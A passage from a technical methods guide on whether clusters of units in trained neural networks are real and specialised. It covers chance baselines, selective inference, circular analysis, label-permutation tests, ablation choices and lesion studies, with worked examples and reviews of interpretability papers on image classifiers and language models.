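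Passing ePAIRS shows that the cloud differs from a single Gaussian, but not that it contains separate groups. The cloud could differ, for instance, because most weights are near zero and a few are large, which puts many arrows close to the coordinate axes. Shuffling each coordinate separately among the units keeps this distribution of weights, so the shuffled cloud is a useful second comparison.

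### Testing a difference that the clustering created

An ordinary significance test for a difference between two clusters' averages is invalid on the same data used to find the clusters, because the algorithm grouped the data to make the clusters different.

Suppose we draw 100 numbers from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then split them into an upper and a lower half. The averages of the two halves will be about 0.8 and −0.8. The standard error of a difference between two groups of 50 is 0.2, so the halves appear to differ by eight standard errors. The ordinary p-value is less than one in a trillion, although all the numbers came from the same curve.

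Collecting new data does not solve the problem if the researcher sorts it with the old clusters. If we draw another 100 numbers and assign each to the nearer cluster, the low numbers will again go to one group and the high numbers to the other. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) showed this with simulated data in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*. They clustered half the data, assigned the other half to those clusters by nearest neighbours, and found that the ordinary test still gave far too many false positives.

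Their solution, selective inference, accounts for how the researcher chose the clusters. It calculates how often random data that produced the same two clusters would show a difference between their averages at least as large as the observed one, if the true averages were equal. The calculation has three steps.

1. Slide the two clusters together or apart along the line between their averages, leaving everything else unchanged.
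2. Find the distances at which the algorithm still returns the same two clusters.
3. Compare the observed distance only with random distances in that range.

In one example, the clusters are 4 apart, and the algorithm would return them only if they were at least 2.8 apart. The corrected test therefore compares 4 only with chance distances of at least 2.8, while the ordinary test compares it with all chance distances from zero up.

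Gao and colleagues developed the method for hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) extends the method to k-means, and *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) extends it to differences in one coordinate, such as a single incoming weight.

The basic version assumes that the dots are independent and that every coordinate follows a bell curve with the same known variance. Trained weights may break these assumptions, because the units in a layer learn together and some inputs vary much more than others. Comparing the results with those from null copies is often more practical, provided the researcher reruns the whole analysis, including the clustering, on each copy.

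### Repeating the result across trained networks

A single network can pass all these tests because of an accident of its training. To show that a design or a task produces clusters, a researcher has to train several networks with different random seeds and compare them.

The units need matching across networks first, because their order is arbitrary. Comparing incoming weights works only for the first layer, where the inputs are the same in every network. For deeper layers, the researcher can run all the networks on the same examples, correlate the activations of every unit in one network with those of every unit in another, and choose the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation. This search will find some similarity even between unrelated networks, so it is worth repeating with untrained networks as a baseline.

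After matching, the adjusted Rand index measures how well two clusterings agree. It counts the pairs of units that share a cluster in both networks and corrects for chance:

ARI = (observed pairs − expected pairs)/(maximum pairs − expected pairs).

An index of 1 means that the clusterings are identical, and random clusterings average 0. Suppose six units form the clusters {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} in one network, and {1, 2, 4} and {3, 5, 6} in another. Two pairs share a cluster in both networks (1 with 2, and 5 with 6). Chance would give 2.4 such pairs on average and perfect agreement would give 6, so the index is (2 − 2.4)/(6 − 2.4) = −0.11, slightly worse than chance. Four of the six units stay in matching clusters, but this is the minimum for any two ways of dividing six units into groups of three.

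The amount of evidence that a result generalises depends on how many networks were trained, not how many dots are plotted. Five networks with 256 units each provide five independent results, not 1,280, because the units in each network were trained together from the same starting point. Hod and colleagues followed this principle in their smaller networks by calculating one p-value for each of five trained networks, averaging the five, and comparing the average with what chance would produce.

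Repeating only the clustering is a weaker check. Wang ran Louvain with ten seeds on the smallest GPT-2, and in every run one community contained all five heads known to help the model copy repeated text. This shows the result does not depend on the random choices in Louvain, but all ten runs used the same trained weights. Wang's measurements on other models are better evidence that the general pattern of coupling recurs, though those models differ in more than their seeds.

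### Clusters without a meaningful task

Every retrained network can be more clustered than its shuffles without the clusters corresponding to recognisable tasks. Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of random noise with random labels, which could only be learned by memorising them. Ten networks trained without dropout memorised all 3,000 images. After pruning, their average n-cut was 8.75, compared with 9.15 for their shuffles, and each network had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. When the researchers used 60,000 images, the networks could not learn the labels, and none had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. Clustering therefore came with learning, even though the networks had learned nothing like logic, arithmetic or recognising shapes.

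Training on two kinds of input did not produce the extra clustering expected from specialised regions, either. Filan and colleagues mixed handwritten digits with pictures of vertical lines that the network had to count. If different regions had specialised in each, they expected the mixture to have a lower n-cut than either kind alone. After pruning, the average n-cut was 7.36 for lines, 8.88 for digits and 7.96 for the mixture. Giving the two kinds of picture separate sets of labels raised the mixture's average to 8.26. The researchers doubt how widely this result applies because the line pictures were artificial.

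Some groups of units found from a network's connections matter to its performance. Filan's *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024) adds that some groups contain units that respond to similar features. But the network's n-cut does not identify which groups these are.

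## Naming the clusters without circular reasoning

Even when a cluster is tighter than chance would produce, its position in the plot does not show what the cluster does. Calling it "logical" is a claim about function, and the strength of that claim depends on what the name was based on.

| Source of the name | What it can show | What makes the argument circular |
|---|---|---|
| The designer's label | What the designer intended | Presenting the label as something the network learned |
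| Inputs that activate the cluster | What the cluster responds to | Choosing the name and confirming it with the same inputs |
| Tasks that suffer without the cluster | Which tasks depend on the cluster | Choosing the name and confirming it with the same test problems |
| The plot itself | Where the dots lie | Treating the match between colours and positions as evidence |

Punjwani and Heck don't explain how they chose their colours, so a reader can't tell which row applies to their plot.

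Names based on task effects are the most relevant to specialisation, but they can still mislead. Suppose removing a cluster harms performance equally on logic, arithmetic and context problems, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If a researcher names the cluster after the task with the largest measured drop, that drop will exceed the mean of the other two by about 2.5 points on average. If the researcher then measured the drops again on new problems of each kind, the average gap would be zero.

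### Circular analysis, or double dipping

Neuroscientists have studied this mistake in detail. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) define a circular analysis as one whose assumptions distort its results, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. A common cause is "double dipping", using the same data to select something and then to analyse the selection. This is harmless only if the selection could not influence the result when there is no real effect.

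Researchers demonstrated the problem of circular reasoning using brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the data to select voxels (small blocks of the scanned brain) whose activity differed between conditions. They split the data only after this selection, using half to train a classifier and half to test it. The classifier identified both the type of object and the judgement with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, but it did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers.

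When they kept the test data out of the selection, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the judgement also fell to chance, but accuracy for the type of object stayed at about 75%. The circular analysis had therefore exaggerated a real effect and produced a false one. Splitting the data had not prevented this, because the selection had already used both halves. The same would happen if a researcher chose which weight vectors to plot by the strength of their responses to all the test problems, then split the problems.

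A real group can also appear to have a preference it lacks. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B but not to condition D. They located the region by comparing A with D, then used the same data to compare A with B. The second comparison was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, because voxels were more likely to be selected if random errors raised their response to A.

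The researchers found at least one analysis of this kind in 57 (42%) of 134 brain-scanning papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They don't think all the papers' main claims were wrong, since some distortions are small and some claims don't rely on the affected analysis. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, estimates that a related problem, presenting existing knowledge as a new discovery, affected more than three thousand studies in a decade. He recommends testing each proposed discovery against a benchmark model that includes the known facts. For a cluster of units, those facts would include each unit's layer and the words it responds to.

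The remedy for double dipping is to keep the labels and the clusters apart until the end:

1. Write down the possible names and the rule for giving one to a unit.
2. Split the test problems into two sets, and use one set to label the units.
3. Have someone who hasn't seen the labels choose the weight vectors, the number of clusters and the view.
4. Compare the labels with the clusters once.
5. Use the other set of problems to measure how strongly each cluster prefers its task.

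Hiding the labels matters even though the weights contain no test results, because someone who can see the label colours may stop adjusting the plot when the colours match the clusters.

### A permutation test for eight nodes

A label-permutation test measures whether labels match clusters better than chance. It keeps the clusters fixed and shuffles the labels among the units.

Suppose a researcher divides eight nodes, the number in Punjwani and Heck's model, into clusters of 3, 3 and 2. A colleague who hasn't seen the clusters labels three nodes "logical", three "mathematical" and two "contextual". There are 8!/(3! × 3! × 2!) = 560 ways to assign these labels. Swapping "logical" and "mathematical" leaves the groups unchanged, so there are 280 distinct groupings. Only one matches the clusters exactly, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/280, or about 0.004.

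To score imperfect matches, we can count the pairs of nodes that share both a cluster and a label.

| How the labels compare with the clusters | Shared pairs | Groupings that score at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| They match exactly | 7 | 1 | 0.004 |
| One cluster of three matches, and one node of the other has the same label as the cluster of two | 5 | 7 | 0.025 |
| A node in a cluster of three and a node in the cluster of two have traded labels | 4 | 19 | 0.07 |
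| Two nodes in different clusters of three have traded labels | 3 | 46 | 0.16 |

With so few nodes, a single trade is enough to lift the p-value above 0.05.

Trying several ways of labelling the nodes makes even a perfect match weaker evidence. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by the number of label schemes tried. Three ways of measuring a node's preference, each with five possible cut-offs, make 15 schemes. With 280 possible groupings, the corrected p-value for a perfect match is then 15/280, or 0.054. Two groups of four nodes allow only 35 groupings, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.029, and trying a second scheme raises it to 0.057. If the researcher chooses the labels after seeing the clusters, the labels can be made to fit any grouping, so a perfect match is certain and has a p-value of 1.

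Multiplying the p-value by the number of labelling schemes tried is too strict when the schemes give similar labels. A fairer method is to shuffle the nodes, apply every scheme to the shuffled nodes, keep the best score and repeat. The researcher then compares the best score from the real data with the best scores from the shuffles.

The test assumes that any node could have received any label if labels and clusters were unrelated. If the nodes come from different layers, the researcher should shuffle labels only within each layer. A low p-value then shows that the labels and clusters are related, but not why.

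### What drives a unit and what it affects

The right label also depends on whether "function" means what drives a unit or what the unit affects. Suppose units R and S receive input x₁, and units T and U receive input x₂. R and T feed the first output, S and U feed the second, and every weight is 1. Grouping the units by input gives {R, S} and {T, U}, while grouping them by output gives {R, T} and {S, U}. If x₁ carried words, x₂ carried digits, the first output was for logic questions and the second was for arithmetic, R would be a "word" unit by input and a "logic" unit by output.

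Lange and colleagues grouped the units of trained networks using two "upstream" measures, which describe what drives a unit, and two "downstream" measures, which describe what it affects. The upstream and downstream groupings agreed little.

| Measure | Two units are similar if | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Their activations vary together across images | Upstream |
| Input sensitivity | The same small changes to an image affect both | Upstream |
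| Output sensitivity | Small changes to either unit affect the outputs in the same way | Downstream |
| Loss Hessian | The effect of one unit on the network's error depends on the other unit | Downstream |

All four measures ignore signs, so units with exactly opposite behaviour count as similar. The researchers also calculated a normalised version of each measure, dividing the similarity of units i and j, Sᵢⱼ, by √(SᵢᵢSⱼⱼ). This stops a few highly variable units from dominating the result.

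They then searched for the clusters with the highest Q, calculated from similarities instead of connections:

Q = Σ (share of all similarity inside the cluster − (share of all similarity involving its units)²).

For units R, S, T and U, each cluster holds half of the similarity in either grouping, so both groupings have Q = 2 × (1/2 − 1/4) = 0.5. A high Q therefore can't show which grouping should be named.

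An exact search is impractical for large layers, so the researchers used eigenvectors to split each layer repeatedly, as long as each split raised Q. They then moved randomly chosen units between clusters to look for improvements. This procedure determined the number of clusters, which rarely exceeded six for a layer of 64 units.

Lange and colleagues trained 270 networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, to recognise handwritten digits. They trained nine for each of 30 settings of weight penalties and dropout. They discarded 21 with accuracy below 80% and compared the remaining 249 with 500 untrained networks. They measured similarity on images not used in training.

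The researchers had expected all the measures to give broadly consistent results, but the two families disagreed, even within one layer of one network. The downstream measures already agreed with each other in untrained networks, so their agreement is not evidence of learning. The upstream measures agreed with each other only after training, and only weakly unless the weight penalties or dropout were strong. Training brought the two families slightly closer, but they remained distinct.

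Dropout raised Q more than either weight penalty did, although the researchers had predicted that dropout would lower Q. The number of clusters barely changed, but the units within each cluster became near copies of one another, perhaps because this let one unit replace another that dropout had switched off. A researcher could easily call such a cluster a module, even though its most distinctive property is that its units are interchangeable.

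The incoming weights of an active ReLU unit in the first hidden layer are exactly its sensitivities to the inputs, so a plot of them is an upstream measure. Units that are close together in the plot will tend to respond to the same inputs. If the researcher names units by the inputs that activate them, the names will match the clusters for this reason alone. Names meant to support a claim of functional specialisation should come from a downstream measurement instead.

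Digit recognition may have no natural division into parts, and larger networks with more varied tasks could show closer agreement between clusters and functions. But researchers can't assume that agreement, so they need to define "function" before they name the clusters.

### Module communities labelled with cognitive skills

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) looked for groups of weight matrices that support the same cognitive skills in three versions of Llama, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. Each "module" was one weight matrix in one layer.

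Another language model, GPT-3.5, assigned the skill labels. It was given a list of skills that included reasoning, working memory and empathy, and it chose the ones needed to answer up to 100 questions in each of 174 multiple-choice datasets.

1. They pruned the model separately for each dataset and recorded the share of each module's weights that survived. They scaled this share down if pruning had changed the model's accuracy.
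2. They combined these scores with the skill labels to give each module a skill profile.
3. They linked modules according to the overlap of their profiles, and used the Louvain algorithm to find communities.

The researchers then used a statistical test and found that the communities had different skill profiles. This result is partly circular because they had used the profiles to form the communities. A fairer test would shuffle the skill labels among the datasets, rebuild the network and count how often the new communities differ as much as the original ones.

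A supporting analysis has a similar problem. The researchers used k-means to group the datasets by their pruning patterns, then tested whether the groups differed in those same patterns. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) calls this double dipping.

Two other tests could more easily have contradicted the idea of specialised modules, and both gave it little support. When the researchers grouped skills by the modules they shared, the groups matched standard categories such as memory and social cognition no better than chance (adjusted Rand index between about −0.05 and 0.08). They also trained selected communities further on datasets that matched their skills. This improved accuracy no more than training the same number of randomly chosen modules, and training all the modules worked best. However, the "random" modules were matrices of the same type from one or two layers away, so the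 comparison could miss some specialisation if neighbouring layers do similar work.

Shared vocabulary or format could explain much of the grouping. GPT-3.5 saw only the text of each question, so it may have given similar skill labels to questions with similar wording. Pruning also depends on the text, so datasets with similar wording may need the same weights. Similar wording would then make skills and modules appear linked. To test this, the researchers could rewrite the questions in a common style and repeat both the labelling and the pruning.

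### Connection patterns that differ by subject

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, take their labels from an exam. As a language model processes a text, they record each neuron's activation at every token and calculate the correlation between every pair of neurons in a layer. The resulting table, which they call the text's neural topology, describes the neurons' activity rather than their weights.

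The researchers applied the method to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, using the ten largest subjects in the MMLU-Pro exam. A simple classifier predicted a question's subject from its topology about 9% better on average than a classifier that used activations. The researchers then averaged the topologies for each subject. The averages for mathematics, physics and engineering had correlations above 0.98 with one another and below 0.95 with the average for law.

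Every pair of subjects had a correlation above 0.9, so the patterns are mostly the same. Two patterns with a correlation of 0.98 share about 96% of their variance, compared with 90% for 0.95. The remaining differences could still be meaningful, but judging them requires a baseline, which a researcher could get by splitting the law questions into random halves and correlating the two averages. If the halves agreed no better than law and physics do, the difference between the subjects would mean little.

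The labels don't depend on the model, which avoids one kind of circularity, but the subjects differ in more than the knowledge they require. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) combines questions from an older test with problems from a science website and two collections of science and theorem problems. GPT-4-Turbo turned the website and theorem problems into multiple-choice questions by extracting short answers from the solutions or writing wrong options. Mathematics, physics and engineering questions can therefore share sources, symbols and style that law questions lack. A classifier that used only word counts would show how well vocabulary alone predicts the subject.

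Zheng and colleagues also searched for individual neurons that affected some subjects more than others. They fixed one neuron at a time at values from −2 to 2 and counted how many answers changed. Neuron 894 in layer 12 changed 3.57 times as many answers in science and technical subjects as in social science. Because this measures a neuron's effect on answers, it is closer to a test of function than the correlations are. But they picked this neuron because its effect was so uneven, so the ratio would probably be smaller on new questions, and they don't describe testing any. The ratio also counts changed answers rather than lost accuracy, and an answer may change easily if the model gives it only slightly more probability than an alternative.

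### Words that sound like reasoning

Researchers can test for vocabulary directly. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied features that sparse autoencoders had found in several language models. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features that responded most differently to worked reasoning and ordinary web text. Many earlier studies used this kind of contrast to label "reasoning features".

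The researchers then inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, this significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, though the increase was small for some. The features whose activation rose may respond to words like "wait" and "therefore" whether or not the text contains reasoning.

For 248 of the remaining features, another language model tried to write two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that strongly activated the feature, such as a passage opening with "Let's break down". The other was a paraphrase that kept the reasoning but left the feature almost inactive. The model found counterexamples for every feature, and none of the 248 features met the researchers' standard for a genuine reasoning feature.

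This standard is strict, because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a long enough search might defeat almost any label. The failure rate on randomly chosen paraphrases would be a better measure of a label's accuracy. Ma and colleagues also tested features one at a time, so they can't rule out reasoning spread across many features. But the tests apply equally well to a "logical" cluster. It should still respond when the same argument is reworded, and should not respond to logical words that occur without an argument.

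### Matched problems for logic, mathematics and context

"Logic", "mathematics" and "context" are hard to separate because most problems involve more than one of them. To solve an algebra word problem, the reader has to understand a situation, infer which quantities matter and calculate. A syllogism depends on the context set by its premises. Context is information that almost any problem may need, rather than a subject like algebra.

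Questions in different categories can also require different forms of answer. In Punjwani and Heck's tests, a cluster that matters more for syllogisms than for algebra might support logic, or it might only help to produce yes-or-no answers. Their geometry questions can help separate these explanations, because they are mathematical but have yes-or-no answers. If the cluster matters as much for geometry as for syllogisms, "logical" is probably the wrong name.

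Matched problems separate these possibilities by changing one property at a time.

| Operation | Yes-or-no answer | Numerical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | All red boxes are heavy. This box is red. Is it heavy? | All red boxes are heavy, and no others are. Three boxes are red. How many are heavy? |
| Arithmetic | There are three red boxes and four blue boxes. Are there seven boxes? | There are three red boxes and four blue boxes. How many boxes are there? |

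A cluster that serves logic should matter more for both problems in the top row, and one that serves yes-or-no answers should matter more for both problems in the left column. To test context, the researcher can write a second version of each problem with several unrelated sentences between the facts and the question. A context cluster should matter more for these longer versions in all four cells. A third version, with unrelated sentences after the question, is needed to check that length alone isn't responsible.

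A real test would need many problems of each type, with similar vocabulary and length. The types should also be about equally difficult for the model, since almost any damage may affect harder problems more.

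## Removing a cluster to see which abilities fail

If a cluster is specialised for logic, the network should fail at logic without it but still do arithmetic. If each dot in the plot represents a unit, a researcher can test this by overriding the activations of the cluster's units while the network runs.

### What to put in place of the activations

Removing a cluster means replacing its units' activations with other values, because the next layer still takes them as input. *Zero ablation* replaces them with zero. *Mean ablation* uses each unit's average over a reference set of inputs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calculates this average separately for each position in the text, from 20,000 samples. *Resample ablation* uses the activations from another input, chosen at random. *Counterfactual ablation* uses the activations from a matched input that has a different answer.

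These choices can give very different results for the same unit. Suppose half the logic questions have the answer yes. A unit's activation is 11 on those questions, 9 on logic questions whose answer is no, and 10 on every arithmetic problem. The next layer subtracts 10. On logic questions, the network answers yes if the result is positive. On arithmetic problems, the network adds the result, which is zero, to an answer that is already correct.

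| Replacement | Logic accuracy | Arithmetic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Zero | 50% (always "no") | 0% (every answer is 10 too low) |
| Mean over all problems (10) | 50% (a guess) | 100% |
| Another problem of the same kind | 50% | 100% |
| A matched problem with the opposite answer | 0% | 100% |

Zero ablation makes the unit look essential for arithmetic because later layers rely on it being near 10, even though it carries no information about any arithmetic problem. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the reference inputs and keep what is constant. The result therefore depends on the reference set. If a unit is at 20 on every logic question and 0 on every arithmetic problem, mean ablation with only logic questions as the reference set would set it to 20 and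 change nothing on logic questions.

The table also shows why researchers can't compare losses across methods. Counterfactual ablation causes twice as much loss on logic as mean ablation, because it supplies wrong information instead of none.

Each method can also push activity out of its normal range. Zeroing a component that is irrelevant to a task can disturb later components that are relevant, as *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out. Mean ablation disturbs the network less, but the mean may be a value that the unit never takes. Resampling uses real values but combines them with activity from a different input.

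Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these methods on one scale. They take a pair of matched inputs with opposite answers and calculate

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

Here v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint of the unit's two activations, and Δ is its activation on the partner input minus its activation on the original. A dose λ of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two answers, and −1 swaps in the opposite answer. In the example, zero ablation gives a dose of −10 on a yes question, which reverses the signal and makes it ten times as large. On a no question the dose is +10, which makes the signal ten times as large without reversing it, so the network always answers no.

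The choice of ablation method does not always change the conclusion. To check this, Han and colleagues repeated one of their tests with zero, mean and counterfactual ablation. Under zero ablation, a domain's neurons still mattered far more to that domain than to others. Reporting at least two methods shows whether a result depends on the choice.

### Important, necessary, sufficient and specialised

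A cluster is necessary for a task if the network fails the task without it. It is sufficient if the network can still do the task with everything else ablated. Neither property implies the other. A unit that passes the input to every later unit is necessary for all tasks, but can't do any of them alone. If a network has two complete copies of an adding mechanism, each copy is sufficient for addition, but neither is necessary.

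A cluster can also be real and make little difference to the network's performance. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) identifies several clusters of neurons in a network trained on modular addition, including two with only four neurons each. Deleting either of these two clusters barely changed the accuracy.

To compare a chosen group with a random one, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, define necessity as

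(accuracy without a random group − accuracy without the chosen group)/accuracy of the intact model.

Their random groups have the same number and types of components as the chosen group and don't overlap with it. It also helps to match the layers and to draw several random groups, since any one may be unusual. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) removed 2,672 neurons of a small language model that had close counterparts in another model. It compared this with removing five random sets of equally many other neurons, each with the same distribution across layers. Removing the chosen neurons harmed the prediction of general text much more. This shows that they are important, but a test on general text can't show whether they are specialised.

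To test for specialisation, the researcher has to remove each cluster in turn and measure accuracy on every task. The table below shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, in two possible outcomes for three clusters. The numbers are invented.

| Outcome | Cluster removed | Logic | Arithmetic | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 21 | 19 | 20 |
| First | B | 20 | 22 | 19 |
| First | C | 19 | 20 | 21 |
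| Second | A | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | B | 3 | 21 | 2 |
| Second | C | 1 | 2 | 19 |

In both outcomes, a researcher who removed only cluster A and tested only logic would see the score fall by about 20 points and might call A the logic cluster. But in the first outcome, removing A, B or C lowers the score on every task by about that much. These clusters are therefore not specialised, though they may be important if removing random groups of the same size lowers scores much less.

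The second outcome contains a double dissociation for every pair of clusters, so the differences can't come from one task simply being more fragile than the others.

Li and Subramani summarise such a table with a specificity gap. This is the drop in accuracy on a task from removing its own group, minus the average drop from removing each of the other groups. For logic, the gap is 21 − (20 + 19)/2 = 1.5 points in the first outcome and 20 − (3 + 1)/2 = 18 points in the second. With 200 problems per task, an accuracy of about 70% has a standard error of about 3 points, so a gap of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance.

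Real models can resemble either outcome, depending on the size of the parts. Across six tasks and five language models, one of Li and Subramani's two methods gave an average gap of 0.7 points for groups of whole attention heads and feedforward blocks, but 29.4 points for groups of single neurons.

### Lesions of clusters found from weights

Hod and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether clusters found from weights alone have functions. They used spectral clustering to divide each image classifier into 16 groups, or 32 for the largest networks. Because layers at different depths do different things, they then split each group by layer and tested each piece separately.

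To remove a piece, they set all the weights into and out of its units to zero. They recorded two results:

- the drop in overall accuracy, which measures importance
- the class range, which is the largest drop in accuracy on any one class of image minus the smallest

If removing a cluster lowers accuracy by 30 points on pictures of the digit 3 and by 2 points on every other digit, the class range is 28. The range would be zero if accuracy fell by 15 points on every digit.

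They repeated both measurements on 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. A cluster and its 19 random groups make 20 in all, so a cluster that does more damage than all the others gets a percentile p of 0.025. The next place gets 0.075, and so on up to 0.975 for the least damaging. The researchers combined the n clusters in a network into a Fisher statistic:

F = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ.

A cluster ranked first contributes 3.69 to this average, and one ranked last contributes 0.03. If the clusters were no different from random groups, F would be about 0.98. Because first places raise the average so much, F can be high even when only some clusters stand out. For example, F would be 1.86 if two of four clusters ranked first and the other two ranked last.

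A second number, the effect measure, describes the typical cluster. It is the average of 2x/(x + μ), where x is the cluster's result and μ is the mean for its random groups. It ranges from 0 to 2, and a cluster whose result equals the mean for its random groups scores 1. If removing one cluster lowers performance by 9 points, removing each of two others lowers it by 1 point, and removing random groups lowers it by 3 points on average, the clusters score 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.83.

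The table gives the results for clusters found from the weights of the whole network. F is not measured in percentage points of accuracy.

| Network and images | F, accuracy drop | Effect, accuracy drop | F, class range | Effect, class range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST digits | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 photographs | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.12 | 0.41 |
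| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet photographs | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.13 | 0.96 |

In all five networks, clusters were highly important more often than expected by chance, but the typical cluster was more important than its random groups in only two. Scores below 1 are weaker evidence against the clusters than they look, because the formula raises the score less for large drops in performance than it lowers it for small ones. If removing random groups lowered performance by 0 or 6 points equally often, the random groups themselves would average 0.67.

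The class ranges give little support to the idea that each cluster handles particular classes. In VGG-16, F was 0.49, so clusters usually had a smaller range than random groups. This is surprising because removing clusters did more damage overall, which leaves more room for differences between classes.

The exception is the VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its F of 2.12 means that unusually many clusters mattered much more for some classes than for others. F was similar with 8 or 12 clusters (1.94 and 2.01). But the effect measure was 0.41, so the typical cluster was less class-specific than the random groups it was compared with. When the researchers trained the same design without dropout or a penalty on large weights, F fell to 1.13.

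### Shared visual features rather than classes

Hod and colleagues also searched for an image that would strongly excite all the units in a cluster at once. If one image can do this, the units probably respond to related features. By this measure, F was significantly above chance for the fully connected digit network (1.32), the CIFAR-10 network (1.46) and VGG-16 (1.72), but not for the small convolutional network (1.10). When the researchers showed each image to the network it came from, the network was in most cases no more confident about the image's class than it was for images made for random groups of units.

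A likely explanation for the whole pattern is that spectral clustering tends to group units in a layer that connect strongly to the same neighbours. Such units receive similar inputs and may detect the same kind of feature, such as an edge or a texture. Removing all of them deletes the feature, while removing a random group takes a few units from many features and leaves others that can still detect those features. Since an edge or a texture helps to identify many classes, the damage spreads across classes.

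An extra experiment shows that such clusters can correspond to parts of a task. Hod and colleagues trained networks to add two digits shown side by side, then clustered the units in the first layer. Almost every cluster responded mainly to one half of the picture, and random groups did so less. However, they measured what activates the units, not which abilities fail when the units are removed.

Redundancy could also explain some of the clusters' importance. If a cluster consists of near copies of one unit, removing them all does damage that removing a random group would not, even though the cluster does nothing more than a single unit does. Hod and colleagues doubt that redundancy explains all of the importance. Clusters of units with correlated activity should contain more copies, yet they were not reliably more important than clusters found from weights. Networks trained without dropout,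 which should have fewer copies, also had important clusters.

Second, the random groups matched the clusters in size and layer but not in weight magnitude. If a clustering method put a layer's strong units in some groups and its weak or dead units in others, some clusters would be very important and others useless. This pattern raises F without raising the effect measure. Comparing the clusters with random groups of similar weight magnitude would test this explanation.

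A year later, the same team's *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022) reached a more confident conclusion, describing image classifiers as often "highly clusterable and locally specialized". In the 2021 results, however, specialisation means that some clusters are important and that their units share visual features, not that the network has a separate part for each class. The tests also used clusters of connections, so they don't show whether groups of nearby dots in a PCA plot would be important too.

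### Redrawing the weights

Dubreuil and colleagues (2022) removed the clustering while keeping the neurons' general statistics, instead of ablating one cluster at a time. They trained recurrent networks on five tasks from neuroscience and gave the connections a low-rank form, so a few numbers per neuron determine the whole table of weights. In a network of rank R, each neuron has 2R numbers for its connections to other neurons, plus one for each input and one for the output. Each neuron can therefore be plotted as a dot whose coordinates include both its incoming and outgoing weights.

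1. Fit a single Gaussian to the cloud of dots, matching its mean and covariance.
2. Draw new neurons at random from the Gaussian and build a new network from them.
3. Run the new network on the task without training it again.
4. If it fails, fit a mixture of two or more Gaussians, one for each cluster, and repeat.

If the network built from one Gaussian works, the task doesn't need clusters, even if the original dots formed some. According to *Review 34*, a reader's notes on the study, networks redrawn from one Gaussian failed on two of the five tasks. These were context-dependent decision-making, in which a cue indicates which of two signals to judge, and delayed match-to-sample, in which the network compares two stimuli separated by a pause. Networks drawn from two clusters could do both, although for the second task the researchers had to adjust the fitted Gaussians with further training.

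A short calculation shows why the first of these tasks needs clusters. Suppose a large network has to report signal x₁ in one context and x₂ in the other. If all its neurons come from one Gaussian centred on zero, and the weights on the context cue are unrelated to the output weights, the average output is

g(c₁x₁ + c₂x₂).

Here c₁ is the covariance, across neurons, between the weight on x₁ and the output weight, and c₂ is the same for x₂. The gain g is the average slope of the neurons' activation function. The cue can lower g by pushing neurons onto the flat part of the function, but that weakens both signals equally. With two clusters, the output can be

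g₁c₁x₁ + g₂c₂x₂.

If the cue for the first context acts only on the second cluster, it lowers g₂ without changing g₁, so the network's output depends mostly on x₁. *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues, 2020) gives the general theory. Having only one population greatly restricts what a network can do, but with enough populations, a network of rank R can approximate any R-dimensional dynamical system.

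The test shows whether a network needs clusters, which is a stronger result than showing that they exist. It is harder to apply to ordinary networks, where training adds learned weights to random starting weights and the two become correlated. Redrawing the learned weights breaks that correlation, so the new network may fail even if the clusters were irrelevant. The fit also needs many more dots than coordinates, so it can't be used on Punjwani and Heck's model, which has only eight nodes.

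### When other parts compensate

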